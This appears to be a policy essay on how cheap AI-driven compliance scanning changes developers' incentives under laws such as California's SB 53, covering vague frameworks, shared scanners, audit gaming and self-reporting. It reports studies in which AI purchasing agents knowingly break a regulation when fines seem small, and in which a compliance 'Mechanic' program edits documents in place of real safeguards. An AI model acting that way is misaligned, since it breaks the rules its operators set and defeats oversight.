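In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. He counts only office work, such as reading the rules, assessing risks and writing reports, not the cost of changing the conduct that a rule targets. He argues that AI can already do some or all of the work behind every duty in the EU AI Act. A model can summarize the Act, draft the technical documentation, analyse training data and make training videos for staff. But cybersecurity still needs human experts, and software can't replace board reviews or public consultations.

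O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a more cautious version of the argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect AI agents to take over many safety tests, parts of cybersecurity, the filing of transparency reports and correspondence with regulators. Some costs would remain. A data centre needs physical guards, some tests need people to write the prompts, and if a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, software can't shorten that wait.

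For a frontier developer, most of the cost of compliance may remain after AI automates the paperwork. Suppose a commitment costs a developer $200,000 in analysis and paperwork, plus $5 million because it delays a release. If AI cut the paperwork to $10,000, the total would fall by less than 4%. But for a chatbot notice, working out what the law requires may be nearly the whole cost. Automated compliance should therefore make violations of simple, visible duties rarer, which are also the duties scanners check most easily, but it gives a developer little new reason to accept a delayed release.

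O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting models that make it much easier for non-experts to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify which models the law covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a cost of at most $10,000 per model. O'Keefe and Frazier offer these figures only as placeholders.

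Such a clause would protect small companies from rules they can't afford to follow and give software makers reason to expect a market. The main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the risk will arrive before the tool is ready. The accuracy test could add years to the delay. To be 95% sure that a tool misses no more than 1% of covered models, a tester would need to see it catch every one of about 300 models known to be covered. That many don't exist, and building them just for the test would be unwise. A trigger makes more sense for paperwork duties, where a late start does less harm.

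### When both sides run the same scanner

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, by Cambridge researchers Marino and Lane (2026), describes how fully automated compliance might work. One program, the Inspector, checks an AI system against the law. If it finds a fault, a second program, the Mechanic, tries to fix it, and the two repeat this until the Inspector finds no more.

The Mechanic can edit code, data, models and documentation, and the documentation will often be the easiest to change. If a system card doesn't mention a promised safeguard, adding a sentence takes far less work than adding the safeguard, and an Inspector that reads only the card will accept either change. Marino and Lane therefore want the Inspector to have complete, current and verifiable information about the system, but they note that verifying what outside suppliers provide is still an open problem.

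When developers and regulators use the same scanner, its mistakes also go unnoticed. Suppose a developer's documents contain 100 violations, and the best scanner on the market catches 90. The developer fixes those 90, so the regulator finds nothing with the same scanner, although ten violations remain. A different scanner that also caught 90%, but made unrelated mistakes, would find about nine of the ten. If the developer had only reworded half of the 90 to get them past the scanner, 55 violations would remain and the shared scanner would still find none.

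The public is still better off than it was with 100 violations, but the regulator can no longer tell ten from 55. It can reduce this problem by keeping a second tool private and asking for internal records at random. O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that companies which properly use an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections or benefit from a presumption that they complied. They would deny this protection to companies that fed the tool misleading information, but a regulator that inspected companies using the tool less often would have fewer chances to discover the deception.

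Self-checks also create records, and plaintiffs in American lawsuits can generally demand documents that bear on their claims. Legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had helped commission the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one anyway for business reasons. A scan that engineers run every night would probably be harder to protect, because it looks even more like ordinary business.

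These records are most dangerous for a company that scans and then does nothing. Under Illinois's biometric law, a log showing that managers knew about a missing consent form could turn a negligent violation into a reckless one, which carries five times the damages. Having many false positives creates a milder version of the problem, because a plaintiff may present them to a jury as ignored warnings unless the company records why it dismissed each one.

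Refusing to scan for violations is also risky, because courts may come to expect developers to scan. In a copyright case that Ohm discusses, a trial court in Hamburg thought a website's ordinary written terms could count as a "machine readable" ban on collecting its images, since language models can now read such terms. That view did not decide the case, and the organization that collected the image links won on another ground. But the same reasoning would make it harder for a developer to say that it couldn't have known about a fault that a cheap scan would have found.

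### Promising less

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework but doesn't specify how much the framework must promise. A developer that promises to have outside experts test every new model, releases eight models a year and misses one test in ten breaks its promise 0.8 times a year on average. With a $1 million penalty and the chances of a sanction used earlier, its expected penalties are $4,000 a year when outsiders rarely notice violations and $72,000 when they usually do. If each exposure also costs $5 million in lost business, the expected loss from exposure rises from $200,000 to $3.6 million a year. The developer can avoid nearly all of these expected losses by changing "will" to "may" in its framework.

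Many frameworks were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%.

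Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. A scanner can compare a framework this vague with a system card, but will rarely find a clear contradiction.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI also assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy, not the separate document Anthropic wrote for SB 53, so its scores are only a rough guide to what California can enforce.

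Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54% by copying the best provision that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion, so low scores are partly a choice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies they counted as leading in AI. One explanation they offer is that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

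Two companies weakened their frameworks while the study was under way:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case through further testing | It may do so "if deemed necessary" |
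| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI progress at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is progress well above "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

Fear of SB 53 penalties probably doesn't explain much of this. Both companies made their changes in 2025, before the law took effect, and xAI published its new version before the legislature passed the bill. They may have seen regulation coming, but a company might also soften a promise because it has proved hard to keep or because competitors promise less. xAI's new version included one firm number, a 50% limit on lying, and outsiders caught the company exceeding it within days, which would teach a cautious lawyer to leave numbers out.

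### What Anthropic changed after SB 53 took effect

The clearest example from after January 2026 is the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated February 24. Earlier versions said that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they couldn't. The new version drops that implied promise, turns some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and adds a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

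Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

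Legal caution better explains how Anthropic divides its documents. Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents. OpenAI also keeps its legal duties and its main safety policy in separate documents. A developer that does this can write the legal document narrowly and put its more ambitious goals in the other policy, where missing a target is not by itself a violation of SB 53.

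The implied promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it probably did little to reduce Anthropic's exposure to SB 53 penalties. That makes the company's explanation more believable, though it doesn't rule out other legal worries. A false statement in a voluntary policy could still lead to a consumer-protection suit, and SB 53 forbids some misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The timing of one company's decision isn't enough to tell these motives apart. A better test would compare policy changes since January 2026 at developers that SB 53 covers with those at developers it doesn't.

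The effect on safety is mixed. Anthropic kept its existing protections and now promises a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models used only inside the company. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that others will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Outside analysts now have fewer promises to check Anthropic's conduct against, but more factual claims to check in its reports.

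SB 53 requires developers to publicly justify material changes to the framework it mandates, which makes it easier to see when they weaken a commitment in it. Stelling and colleagues had complained that when companies gave no reasons for a change, outsiders couldn't tell a sensible correction from a weakened promise. The requirement doesn't cover voluntary policies that developers keep separate from the framework.

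### Knowing less and writing less

A developer with a vague framework can still incriminate itself in a system card. The Midas Project's case over GPT-5.3-Codex relied heavily on shortcomings that OpenAI had admitted in its card. Without those admissions, the watchdog would have had much less evidence. Cheap document scanning therefore puts candid developers at a disadvantage, at least when there is no penalty for leaving shortcomings out.

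The same incentive applies to tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a flaw that would break the law, and a test to find it costs $50,000. If the flaw would carry a 9% chance of a $1 million penalty, the developer's expected penalty without the test is $18,000. The test costs more than it could save in expected penalties, even before the developer pays to fix anything. A test that finds the flaw also creates a record that the developer knew about it.

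There seems to be no public evidence that AI developers have cut tests for this reason. The nearest example is Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare a model dangerous. The feared consequence was a self-imposed pause rather than a fine, but in both cases, the worse the consequences of a bad result, the less a developer wants to find one. Developers also have strong reasons to test, since they need to know what they are selling and can lose customers if a model fails in public.

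SB 53 leaves developers some room to disclose less. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the act dropped testing disclosure requirements that had been in SB 1047, the vetoed bill. Large developers must still summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. But a developer that runs three tests has less to summarize than one that runs ten, and an outsider who sees three good results can't tell whether the developer ran seven other tests.

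A company can also send bad news through its lawyers so that attorney-client privilege may shield it from investigators. The privilege is useful because people who can speak frankly to a lawyer are more likely to learn how to comply. But if engineers are allowed to describe a failed test only in a memo to the legal department, the colleagues who could fix the problem may never hear about it. That would make the model less safe as well as harder to investigate.

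### Choosing words for machine readers

Listed companies have already adapted their writing to software. Investment firms have long used programs to download company filings and judge their tone, often by counting negative words. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, first circulated in 2020, Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang estimated how often software, rather than a person, downloaded each company's filings. They found that companies with more of these downloads produced filings that were easier for software to process.

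These companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Programs had previously relied on a general psychology dictionary. After the new list came out, companies with many machine readers cut back on its words relative to the negative words in the older dictionary. Better business results don't easily explain this, because they should have reduced both kinds of negative word. A second test, based on the 2018 release of the early language model BERT, also found that companies adjusted to the new model.

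An AI developer could likewise write that a model "gave inconsistent accounts of its actions" instead of saying it "deceived" its testers. Current language models would detect that substitution far more easily than a word list would. They have more trouble when a company omits the fact or describes it so generally that several readings are fair.

Companies at higher risk of lawsuits adjusted their tone less, presumably because hiding bad news from investors can be illegal. This suggests that cheap scanning improves disclosure only if the law also punishes misleading omissions, and that otherwise companies mostly learn which words to avoid.

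### Gaming a regular audit

Regulators increasingly ask companies for the same figures repeatedly, which gives companies time to learn the auditor's habits. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this problem in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*. Their simulated company changes only its reports, unlike the firm in Jin, Sokol and Wagman's model, which redesigns its conduct to escape detection.

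In each of 12 rounds, the company reports a measure of how fairly its AI system treats people, and the size of its sample. The auditor commits in advance to a rule for when to check. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the true and reported figures is too large to be chance. Small samples are noisy, so the auditor has to allow bigger gaps. When the reported figure is 50%, the allowed gap is about 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people and 9.8 points for a sample of 100.

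A company that overstates its fairness by five points is therefore caught with the larger sample and safe with the smaller one. The table gives the average round in which the auditor first flagged the company, counting from zero:

| Audit rule | Company always adds five points | Company shrinks the sample and adds five points | Company adds five points only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 5 | 5 | Never | Never |
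| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four rounds chosen at random but known to the company | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4 | Never | Never |

Two subtler strategies were less successful. When a company calculated its figure five ways and reported the best, an auditor who checked every third round caught it after 2.7 rounds on average, or 4.2 rounds if the auditor used a stricter standard to avoid false alarms across several audits. A company that reported figures two rounds out of date was caught after 6.4 rounds on average.

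Shrinking the sample also hides who is affected. When the company always added five points and faced an audit every third round, the simulation recorded 400 units of harm among people in the unaudited samples. When the company also shrank the sample, that figure fell to 39, but another 534 units appeared among the people it had left out. Burnat and Davidson warn against adding the two figures because they measure different groups. A regulator that looked only at the reported samples would mistakenly see a 90% reduction in harm.

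No rule caught the company that behaved honestly only in audited rounds, because it always knew when an audit was coming. Keeping the audit schedule secret would largely defeat this strategy. If the auditor privately picked four of the 12 rounds at random, a company that misreported in six rounds would have about a 97% chance of being audited in at least one of those six, and a company that misreported in only one round would have a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round.

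The simulated companies follow fixed scripts, with settings loosely based on European content-moderation data, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real companies cheat. They do show that frequent audits are not enough. For example, if developers had to report how often they lost control of their agents, the regulator would need to specify how many agent runs to examine as well as how often to report.

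### When AI agents decide whether to comply

Developers that automate compliance will leave some decisions to AI agents, which may respond to penalties differently from a company's managers. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company, to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200.

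When told only that the regulation required certified suppliers, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. The prompt was then changed to add that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount as the saving from breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. When a large fine was likely, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

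Comparing the gain from a violation with the expected penalty explains why a small fine deters less than a large one, but not why a small fine deters less than no stated fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this second result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. Some of the models apparently treated the regulation's fine the same way.

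Other details in the prompt mattered as much. When it mentioned only that a regulation with a small fine existed, and the user cited an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. Publicized enforcement could therefore quickly change the behaviour of companies that use such agents, provided that the news reaches the agents.

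The experiment covered one small purchase, with 25 attempts per condition, so each percentage can be off by about ten points. Most of the models were open ones that companies can run themselves, and stronger models may behave differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an agent will treat its safety framework as binding, especially just before a launch. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to state rules as commands and, for models like Gemini, to leave the size of the fine out of the prompt.

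In 96% of more than 6,700 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. Reading its agents' logs therefore helps a company catch mistakes early. If the company doesn't read them, a plaintiff could use them as written evidence that its system considered the rule and broke it.

### Rules that leave less room to adapt

**Minimum content** requirements are the most direct answer to vague frameworks. For each dangerous capability, a law could require the developer to state which test it will run, what result will trigger action, which safeguards must then be in place, and who can approve an exception. A company could score 54% by borrowing from its peers, so much more specific frameworks already seem feasible. But CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. If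 legislators continue to copy current practice, developers that weaken their frameworks now will also lower the future legal minimum.

Developers need to be able to correct mistaken promises. A law could allow changes at any time but hold each model to the framework in force when its final tests began. A developer could then improve its framework for the next model without rewriting a limit that the current model had just exceeded.

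Required tests prevent developers from choosing to remain unaware of violations, if skipping a test costs more than running it. With a 9% chance of a sanction, the penalty for skipping a $50,000 test would have to be at least about $556,000, which is below SB 53's cap. For a $1 million test, it would have to be about $11 million. The law would also need to set a minimum number of runs and require developers to publish every result, not just the good ones. Burnat and Davidson point out that a minimum sample can wrongly flag a company with few users to study, so small products would need an exception.

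**Standard data formats** make rewording less useful. A developer can describe a 3% rate of deception in many ways, but it has little freedom when a form asks for the rate, the number of runs and the test version. The developer can still choose a favourable definition of deception, so the regulator has to write it, as it would for losses of control.

**Credit for self-reporting** can make honest testing less risky. Since 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency has generally waived the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it promptly, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, which a full amnesty would let the company keep. Some states go further and keep environmental self-audits out of court. This encourages companies to look for problems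 but also lets them hide damaging facts by putting them in an audit.

Companies don't earn the agency's discount if a government inspector or a private plaintiff would have found the violation anyway. If AI law had the same condition, a developer could rarely earn a discount for reporting a missing web page that any scanner would detect. Discounts would go mainly to developers that reported internal violations, such as a skipped review. Outsiders so rarely discover these that the discount would have to cancel nearly all of the penalty to give developers a reason to report them.
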